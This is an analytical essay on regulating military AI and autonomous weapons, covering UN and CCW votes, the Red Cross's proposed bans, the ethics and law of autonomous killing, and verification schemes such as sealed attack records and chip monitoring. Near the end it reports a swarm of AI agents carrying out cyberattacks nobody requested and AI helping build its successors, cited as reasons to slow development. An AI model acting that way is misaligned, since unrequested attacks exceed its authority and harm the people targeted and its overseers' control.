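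UN members held talks on military AI over three days in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants did not agree on any of the proposals, though most wanted more consultations.

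The third resolution passed in committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. American opposition in 2025 evidently persuaded few other governments to withdraw their support.

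These votes complicate the American case. In 2023 and 2024 the United States could argue that voluntary shared rules, some of which it had written, made a treaty unnecessary. By 2026 it had declined to endorse the latest set and stayed away from talks about what should come next. It now seems closer to the view that existing law and its own national policies are enough. The United States and Russia also helped weaken the outcome of separate talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

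### Whether the rules have changed anything

A fair test of voluntary rules is whether they have changed what a military does, for example by leading it to withdraw a program after a legal review, delay a deployment until crews had better training, or use the declaration's standards to investigate a wrongful strike. No government appears to have publicly named such a case.

Policies that resemble the declaration are weak evidence that it changed countries' conduct, because many predate it. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and reissued its directive on autonomous weapons a few weeks before announcing the declaration, so the United States was mostly asking others to accept what it already did. Britain published detailed rules for military AI in November 2024, but they implemented a 2022 policy. The declaration could have done more to change the conduct of countries without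 such policies, though few of them have much military AI.

The 2026 war in Iran was an obvious occasion to apply the rules. According to Klare, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which analyses data to help identify targets, during the air campaign from February to April. Under the declaration, senior officials should have overseen its use, and the officers relying on it should have known where it was likely to fail. The military may have met both standards, but there seems to be no public account of how it applied them in Iran, or of any target it rejected because of them.

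Secrecy makes it harder to show that voluntary rules work. A lawyer who persuades engineers to fix a dangerous drone may prevent many deaths without outsiders hearing about it. Militaries could provide some evidence without revealing how their weapons work, for example by publishing how many AI systems they reviewed each year and how many they rejected or restricted. If a country reviewed 80 systems and rejected or restricted none, outsiders would have reason to ask how demanding its reviews were.

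### Training and a shared vocabulary

Supporters reply that three years is too short to judge rules that many armed forces are still learning to use. Dutch and South Korean diplomats have defended a gradual approach at the United Nations, arguing that states are still developing national policies. According to Yang's *Machine warfare is coming*, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, thinks a major convention is unlikely soon and recommends practical dialogue instead. At A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026) led discussions on how to put the principles into practice.

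The Patriot accidents show why training could matter more than another prohibition. The Army already required "positive human control", so a treaty with the same requirement might not have saved the three airmen. A crew that had practised with false tracks might not have fired. The declaration's measures on training and automation bias address that failure directly, and a military can adopt them regardless of what its rival does.

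Vocabulary is different because rivals have to settle it together. The declaration's endorsers acknowledged that people understand "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently, so they supplied working definitions. Those definitions may help Canada and Portugal write compatible rules, but China and Russia have not accepted them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) says that China wants agreement through dialogue. One Chinese specialist has proposed talks on terminology, which would not require a treaty.

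## The view that binding law is needed, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

About 100 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, because voluntary rules leave each government to decide how much human control is enough. The Red Cross supports them, as does Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for binding rules since 2013. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged a conference in Geneva to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The conference gave itself two more years to write an "instrument" that may not be legally binding.

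The treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, and not software that advises officers or nuclear command and control.

### What the treaty would ban

Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes two bans that the ICRC wants. The first would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. A weapon that keeps learning after an army deploys it would probably fall under this ban, because it would have changed since its engineers tested it. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people. It would outlaw a border gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses, even if no civilians live nearby.

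Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. Under recommendations the ICRC published in 2021, they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. Commanders would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, so the ICRC is partly asking them to make their current practice legally binding.

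These limits would settle most of the questions that the Shenzhen understanding left open about the colonel's swarm of 100 drones. She could send it to hunt armoured vehicles in an empty desert for half an hour if she could recall it, but she could not send it over a town or tell it to attack people carrying rifles. She would also break the rules if jamming cut her recall signal and the drones carried on. This is a serious restriction, since armies want drones like Russia's V2U largely because they work without a radio link.

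Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls for a protocol with the same structure, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the aim as "meaningful human control over the use of force". The limits on targets, places and times give that phrase a definite meaning. Without them, it would be about as vague as Xi's promise to keep AI under human control.

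### The moral argument

The moral case is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a stored profile. Taking a life is grave enough that a person should have to decide to do it, and a weapon's software does not understand what it is doing. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Egypt's delegate told the UN in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

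Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom they could lawfully kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, because the man seemed too much like himself. A drone programmed to attack anyone in the enemy's trenches would have fired at him.

Opponents can reply that soldiers are also cruel, that machines don't take revenge, and that a gunner shelling a position 20 kilometres away can't see his victims either. If autonomous weapons improved until they killed eight civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, people who objected to them only because they make mistakes should accept them. But people who think it wrong in itself for a machine to kill would still reject them, and would have to justify the two extra deaths.

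The moral argument is much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target objects such as missiles, because hardly anyone thinks an object has a right to have a human decide whether to destroy it.

### The legal argument

Treaty supporters accept that humanitarian law already binds the colonel, but they think it gives her too little guidance. The duty of precaution, for example, doesn't settle whether she must check each vehicle or may rely on the drones' test results, or how long after launch her checks remain good enough. One army's lawyer might approve only a half-hour search of empty desert, while another's might approve a day-long search of farmland, and both could defend their advice. A treaty could set the same limits for both armies.

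Supporters also fear that nobody would answer for a wrongful killing. If a drone in the swarm destroyed a bus with 12 people aboard, a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict the colonel, who never meant to attack civilians and relied on tests that the drone had passed. The engineers didn't choose the bus either. But the same problem arises with human pilots, since a pilot who bombs a bus by honest mistake usually commits no crime. In both cases the state remains responsible for what its forces did. A treaty would help more by requiring commanders to set and record limits for each attack, so that investigators could find out who had been careless.

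### The security argument

Stop Killer Robots warns in Excélsior that autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly. Human rights groups worry that terrorists and repressive governments will get them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A government that wants to massacre protesters needs many soldiers willing to shoot them, but with enough armed drones it might need only a few operators. Leaders may also start wars more readily if they expect to lose machines instead of soldiers.

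A treaty on autonomous weapons ought to appeal to the great powers, which have little to gain if militias can buy weapons that once only rich armies could afford. It would not bind terrorist groups, but it could stop companies from selling to them. It would work less well against groups that assemble drones from civilian parts and copied software.

Human Rights Watch and its partners want rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. Observers disagree about whether the weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts. Part of the dispute is probably about what "fully autonomous" means.

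### How a treaty might work without the great powers

The American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink explained in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) how a norm can spread before every powerful state accepts it. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, many others follow quickly, partly because their leaders want approval at home and abroad. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted. The campaign to ban anti-personnel mines was one of their examples.

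By a simple count of states, the norm against uncontrolled autonomous weapons passed that tipping point long ago. In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members, or 84%, voted for a resolution urging negotiations. But Finnemore and Sikkink also argued that some states are critical, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. The critical states surely include the United States, China, Russia and Israel. A government that has no autonomous weapons also gives up little by voting against them.

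Supporters expect a treaty to put pressure even on states that refuse to join. The pressure might begin with stigma, which lowers the value of having the weapon. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state got 5 from deploying alone and 3 from joint restraint. If stigma lowered the value of deploying by more than 2 for every state, each would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. If deploying alone were worth 21, stigma would have to lower that value by more than 18. So stigma is much more likely to work against a type of drone than against a technology that leaders expect to decide the whole competition.

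Allies could add to the pressure. If Germany and Italy joined the treaty, the United States might have to leave the banned drones out of joint operations with them. Banks and pension funds could refuse to invest in the manufacturers, as many already do with makers of cluster munitions. Members could also forbid their companies to supply parts, though this would be difficult for parts that also have civilian uses. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U runs on a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor, hardware of a kind also used in factory robots.

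This pressure might have little effect on Russia, which is already fighting a war under heavy sanctions. Its arms industry depends on the state, so foreign investors have little influence. Belarus and North Korea, its closest military partners, voted with it in October. Suppliers who already evade sanctions to sell Russia electronics would be unlikely to stop because of a new treaty.

China is a more hopeful case. It has abstained in UN votes on autonomous weapons rather than voting no, perhaps because it doesn't want to side with Russia against the African and Latin American governments whose goodwill it seeks. It is also a major exporter of drones, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could close some markets to it. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but joined in 2020. However, that treaty requires governments to assess the weapons they export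 and doesn't require their own armies to give up any.

The United States has more allies and more private arms companies than either rival, so the treaty would probably put the most pressure on Washington. American officials have reason to object, because a rule that restrained the United States through its allies and investors but left Russia almost untouched would be a poor example of a shared limit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", IBTimes UK reports, although he wasn't speaking about autonomous weapons in particular.

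A treaty without the great powers could still save lives in wars between smaller states and slow the spread of autonomous weapons. It would do less to limit the weapons that the United States, China and Russia might use against each other.

### How consensus works in the CCW

The CCW is a general convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. Each protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, even one it would not have to join. A state may want to do so because a protocol would stigmatize the weapons it covers, even for states that had not joined.

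A text passes by consensus if no party formally objects, and any party can also hold up the agenda or the final report. Consensus is hard to reach in a large group even when each state is unlikely to object. If each of 128 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a text would pass only about 28% of the time, and with a 2% chance, about 8%. Governments don't decide independently, however, since a reluctant state can often stay silent while another objects.

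The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties last banned a new type of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995. They added a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.

Russia has favoured the CCW, a forum in which it can block a treaty by itself. At the UN in 2023, its delegate called the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons the only ideal forum because it includes the states doing the research and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He also opposed any binding instrument or moratorium and said that the weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

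### From the September text to the November mandate

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they told the expert group to write a set of elements for a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the group's talks, American and Russian opposition put an agreement in doubt, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The next day 128 countries accepted a text that defines the weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had therefore accepted a common description of the weapons, and the remaining dispute was mainly over whether to accept duties about them.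 Human Rights Watch and its partners thought the elements in the group's report could serve as the basis for a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty wanted to move quickly. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty within a year. On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Ireland-led group wanted experts to hold three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United States had proposed in early October to spend five years on a non-binding instrument.

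The Review Conference, which the CCW's parties hold every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. Excélsior had reported the week before that Russia was trying to stop the European Union, one of the observers, from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. The first day's obstruction may have had as much to do with Ukraine as with autonomous weapons.

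Delegates carried on informally. By Thursday Russia was demanding edits to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats thought Russia was acting in bad faith, whereas the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to the Guardian's account in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. But the Americans were also reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, and Russia's obstruction meant they did not have to block one themselves.

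The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Treaty advocate Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reports that the expert group has until 2028 to write it and will recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol.

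A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee knew from the start it was writing a convention, while the expert group must agree on both the content and the legal form, and each party will be able to object to either.

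The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one because it covers an instrument rather than only elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding outcome was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. An unnamed diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but had left it possible. The United States and Russia conceded nothing on legal form, but the two-year timetable is closer to the one year that campaigners wanted than to the five that Washington wanted.

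### Who changed sides in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has also voted every year since 2023 on resolutions about autonomous weapons, separately from the Dutch and South Korean resolutions on military AI. Its disarmament committee passed the first by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 it passed the latest by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The totals are similar despite some important changes.

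| State | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| Israel, North Korea | Abstained | Against |
| Russia, Belarus | Against | Against |
| India, Mali, Niger | Against | No longer against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained |

Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also abstained in 2023. Excélsior names only China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the nine countries that abstained in 2026.

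The loss of one yes vote means little, because small states often miss committee votes. In 2024, 161 states voted for the text in committee, and five more, including Botswana and Grenada, supported it in the full Assembly (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*).

The resolutions have also become more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 resolution urged states to negotiate rules, and almost as many states voted for it as for the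 2023 resolution.

This also helps explain the change in the American vote. When the United States voted yes in 2023, its delegate said it supported the secretary-general's report but opposed any parallel process that would weaken the CCW's expert group. By 2026 the resolution included a request that the United States had always resisted, and the Trump administration was voting against UN texts on military AI more generally. The switch still matters, because the United States supported the first resolution and joined Russia in voting against the latest one.

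Fewer states show support for a treaty when doing so requires more of them. The resolution that 163 states voted for doesn't bind them. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. Fifty states signed the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, and seven proposed the one-year plan.

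### China's position

China neither voted against nor abstained on the Dutch and South Korean resolution in 2025, so its abstentions on other texts do not seem to reflect a general dislike of UN talks on military AI. It is more careful about texts that could lead to rules for particular weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous and supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

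The kind of treaty that China has in mind would forbid very little. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five basic features:

- They are lethal.
- They carry out the whole task without human control.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn by themselves and may develop beyond what people expect.

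If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an army could escape the ban by adding an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon with all five anyway, and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. The ICRC's proposal goes much further. It would ban any autonomous drone that targets people, even one that is well tested, obeys recall orders and never hits civilians.

In November 2026 China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to Bot Mutiny and Antena 3, which both rely on the Guardian. China risked little by doing this, since Russia was already objecting. A protocol that used China's definition would also not restrict China's drones, and it would make China look more responsible than the United States.

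According to Antena 3, the American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met during the week of the conference. This gives some official support to Scott Bessent's televised account of the Shenzhen meeting, but both accounts come from the American side.

Other governments could test China's openness by asking whether the protocol should ban specific weapons, such as a border gun that fires at people by itself but has an off switch. If China said yes, it would have moved well beyond its 2022 definition.

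### Whether to leave the CCW

States that want a stronger treaty could write one elsewhere. Campaigners favour the General Assembly, which decides by majority. Willing states could also hold their own conference, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove Russia's veto and let in states that do not belong to the convention. Some of these states are already angry at being excluded from the negotiations. On the conference's last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president about it, Antena 3 reports. A majority could also keep the ban on weapons that target people, which would have little chance of surviving if the talks required consensus.

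The states that make autonomous weapons might not join a treaty on them. In 2017 a majority at the UN adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Arms Trade Treaty did better. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus, but within days the General Assembly adopted it by vote. China joined in 2020. Russia never has, and the United States signed but said in 2019 that it would not ratify.

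The threat of leaving the CCW might also improve what it produces. A government that expects a treaty anyway has a reason to help write it. This probably applies to the United States, whose allies might join, and to China, which would want its own definition in the text. Russia would have less reason to care, because it could ignore a treaty written elsewhere.

Much depends on the countries between the two camps, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which are developing their own AI weapons. Antena 3 counts all six among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. Britain had not signed the October call for a negotiating mandate, but France and Germany had, which is hard to reconcile with Antena 3's account. HeadTopics says France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding rules, which may explain the discrepancy.

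If most of these countries joined a treaty outside the CCW, it would cover a large part of the world's arms industry and give the United States a real problem with its allies. Without them, the treaty would mostly bind states that have no autonomous weapons. Supporters could spend the next two years trying to persuade these governments while the expert group meets, then turn to the General Assembly if Russia blocks a protocol again in 2028. The drawback of waiting is that armies will keep buying the weapons in the meantime.

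## The view that only limits that can be checked will hold

Supporters of verification think a state keeps a limit when it expects its rival to notice cheating in time to respond, so diplomats should write rules about things a rival can see. The Red Cross, for example, would let a colonel send a drone swarm over empty desert as long as she could call it back. A treaty could easily state this rule, but a rival watching by satellite couldn't tell whether the drones obeyed recall orders. Supporters of verification might prefer a cap on the number of armed drones near a border to a more humane rule about how the drones select targets, because inspectors can count drones.

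Supporters of verification accept much of the sceptics' case, including the point that a state needs far more patience to hold back when cheating takes a long time to detect. But they want to find the parts of the technology where cheating can be detected quickly, and limit those. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on weapons that states can monitor with enough confidence, and on behaviour that could escalate a crisis.

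### What an inspector learns by looking

Rival states could reduce distrust by letting each other inspect their forces, but they seldom do, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspector how to win a war. For example, an inspector who opens every hangar on an air base to look for banned missiles will also learn how many of the aircraft can fly.

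In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. For an agreement between them to work, monitoring must be good enough that the first state gains nothing by cheating (the transparency requirement). It also must not reveal so much about the first state that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

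Some illustrative numbers, which leave out discounting, show how the two interact. Suppose a state can spend 1 a year on a secret weapon and has a 20% chance of finishing it each year. Having the weapon would be worth 30 more to the state than getting caught, so a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The agreement gives the state benefits worth 10, which it loses if its rival detects the programme or the finished weapon appears. If t is the rival's chance of detecting an unfinished programme within the year, cheating doesn't pay when:

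10 × (0.2 + 0.8t) ≥ 5, or t ≥ 0.375

If the weapon were worth 50, the expected gain would be 9 and t would have to reach 0.875. Suppose that any inspection with a better than 60% chance of detection would also reveal the positions of the state's air defences. The two states could then limit the first weapon, using inspections with a 38% to 60% chance of detection, but they could not limit the weapon worth 50.

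Coe and Vaynman also conclude that rivals could limit even a decisive weapon if inspections revealed no other secrets, which ought to trouble the sceptics. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's cheating at once and respond as it would have done without an agreement, so signing would not leave it worse off. The difficulty is therefore that inspections would also reveal other secrets.

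That argument assumes the rival will respond to violations. A state that expects no response has little reason to fear being caught cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

Iraq is the harshest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would put him in danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign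 that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is hard to establish, since some American leaders wanted him gone for other reasons, but recordings of his meetings support their account of his fears.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. The Americans first proposed inspecting any site at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

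A neutral inspector can also help if both sides trust it to keep secrets and report cheating. Better satellites can help by reducing the need for visits. Coe and Vaynman add that open societies are easier to monitor from outside. A Chinese analyst can learn a good deal about American data centres from newspapers and company accounts, but an American analyst has less to read about Chinese ones, so Washington would probably want more inspections than Beijing.

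### Tanks, nuclear material, pathogens and AI

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe explain this with two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

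| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What have states agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Yes | Throughout armies, with few civilian uses | Limits on numbers, with restricted inspections |
| Nuclear material | Not easily, since one plant can make fuel for reactors or bombs | At a few separate sites | A ban on most states making weapons from it, with intrusive inspections |
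| Pathogens | Not easily | By few military units, but throughout medicine and industry | A ban on weapons, without routine inspections |
| AI | Rarely | Increasingly throughout both | No limit with inspections |

Limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is widely used for both, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons entered this zone in the 1970s, once spacecraft could do many jobs. When the superpowers discussed banning these weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle because a craft able to repair satellites could also wreck them. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

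Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found that five had been in the dead zone at some point. The only treaty reached on a technology in that zone was the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect AI to be just as difficult to limit, since the difference between a military system and a civilian one will probably be hidden in the code.

This forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons, so the 24 they studied did not include AI. "AI" also covers things that rank very differently on their scales. An engineer can carry a drone's targeting software on a memory stick, while training the largest models takes buildings that satellites can see. In that respect the largest models resemble nuclear material, but they are closer to pathogens in how widely people use them, because one data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an air force.

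For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. The drawback is that a rival learns of a violation only after it has happened. The most detailed scheme for checking human control of weapons has the same drawback.

### Sealed records of each attack

An inspector at an air base could look for gun mounts and bomb bays but could not see whether a drone waits for a person's order before it attacks. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting a remotely controlled weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Armies would be unlikely to let a rival read their code, and they could load a different version once the inspector had left. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that an American government commission on AI called arms control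 for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, would instead check attacks afterwards. Altmann's 2024 version of their scheme works like this:

1. When an operator orders an attack, her console records what was on her screen, her hands on the controls, her command, and who she and her commander are.
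2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash with the time. It also sends them to a similar box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
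4. The army keeps the full records. An international organisation collects only the hashes, during inspections or over a secure link.
5. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks. It picks some at random and others because they look suspicious, then checks that the records still match their hashes.

The scheme would stop an army from rewriting a record after a scandal. Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armies already routinely record remote attacks.

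A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army might feed the box a staged video of an operator at work, or fly undeclared drones that have no box. It might also keep an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war, and there would be no illegal attack to find until then. Altmann admits that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

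Gubrud and Altmann respond to the problem of the hidden mode by arguing that large-scale development and testing would be hard to conceal. Their shorter paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, relies on inspections and national intelligence to reveal anything big enough to be a strategic threat. This argument is more convincing for a new kind of swarm than for a software update to drones an army already flies, because engineers could do much of the update's testing in simulation.

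The records would be better at exposing someone who approves whatever the machine suggests, such as the officer who spent ten seconds on each of 500 targets, because the time stamps would show how fast the approvals came. Altmann suggests that outsiders could also look for reactions too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

A state could also refuse to hand over its records because the video might reveal how well its sensors work or contain evidence of a war crime. Waiting a year is meant to remove the video's military value, but in a long war last year's tactics may still be in use. A government could also say, sometimes truthfully, that enemy shelling had destroyed the console.

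Gubrud and Altmann's rule is also stricter than the one the Red Cross wants. It would require a person to choose every target, which would forbid the colonel's half-hour search of the desert. It would also rule out drones like Russia's V2U in the conditions they were built for, because the weapon must be in contact with the console when it attacks. Sealed records could probably also support the Red Cross's looser rule. The box would seal the area, duration and type of target the colonel had set, and inspectors would later compare them with the drones' logs.

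### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Some people want to limit AI itself, not just the weapons that use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* had been published that July.

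Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. It also outlines a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge.

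Evaluators could tell Americans whether an American company was keeping its word, but Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators chosen by Anthropic. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese evaluators, who might steal their models. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Global Times, a Chinese newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

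Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related objection within the United States, asking whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may well benefit from a slower race, which is a good reason to want inspectors whom the companies don't choose.

*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues for slowing AI development before verification is in place, partly to gain time to develop checks against covert work. Strict supporters of verification would object because each government would have to trust the other until those checks were ready.

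### Chips, buildings and people

Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. If 100,000 chips use about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the site needs 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

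Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check limits on how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

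Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But sampling can't find chips that inspectors don't know about.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues combine six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were unrelated, all six together would miss one in 64. But a government that controls both the data centre and its staff might defeat several layers at once. Baker's team says that many of the devices don't exist yet or still need rigorous testing.

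| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large new data centres | What the chips are doing | Available now |
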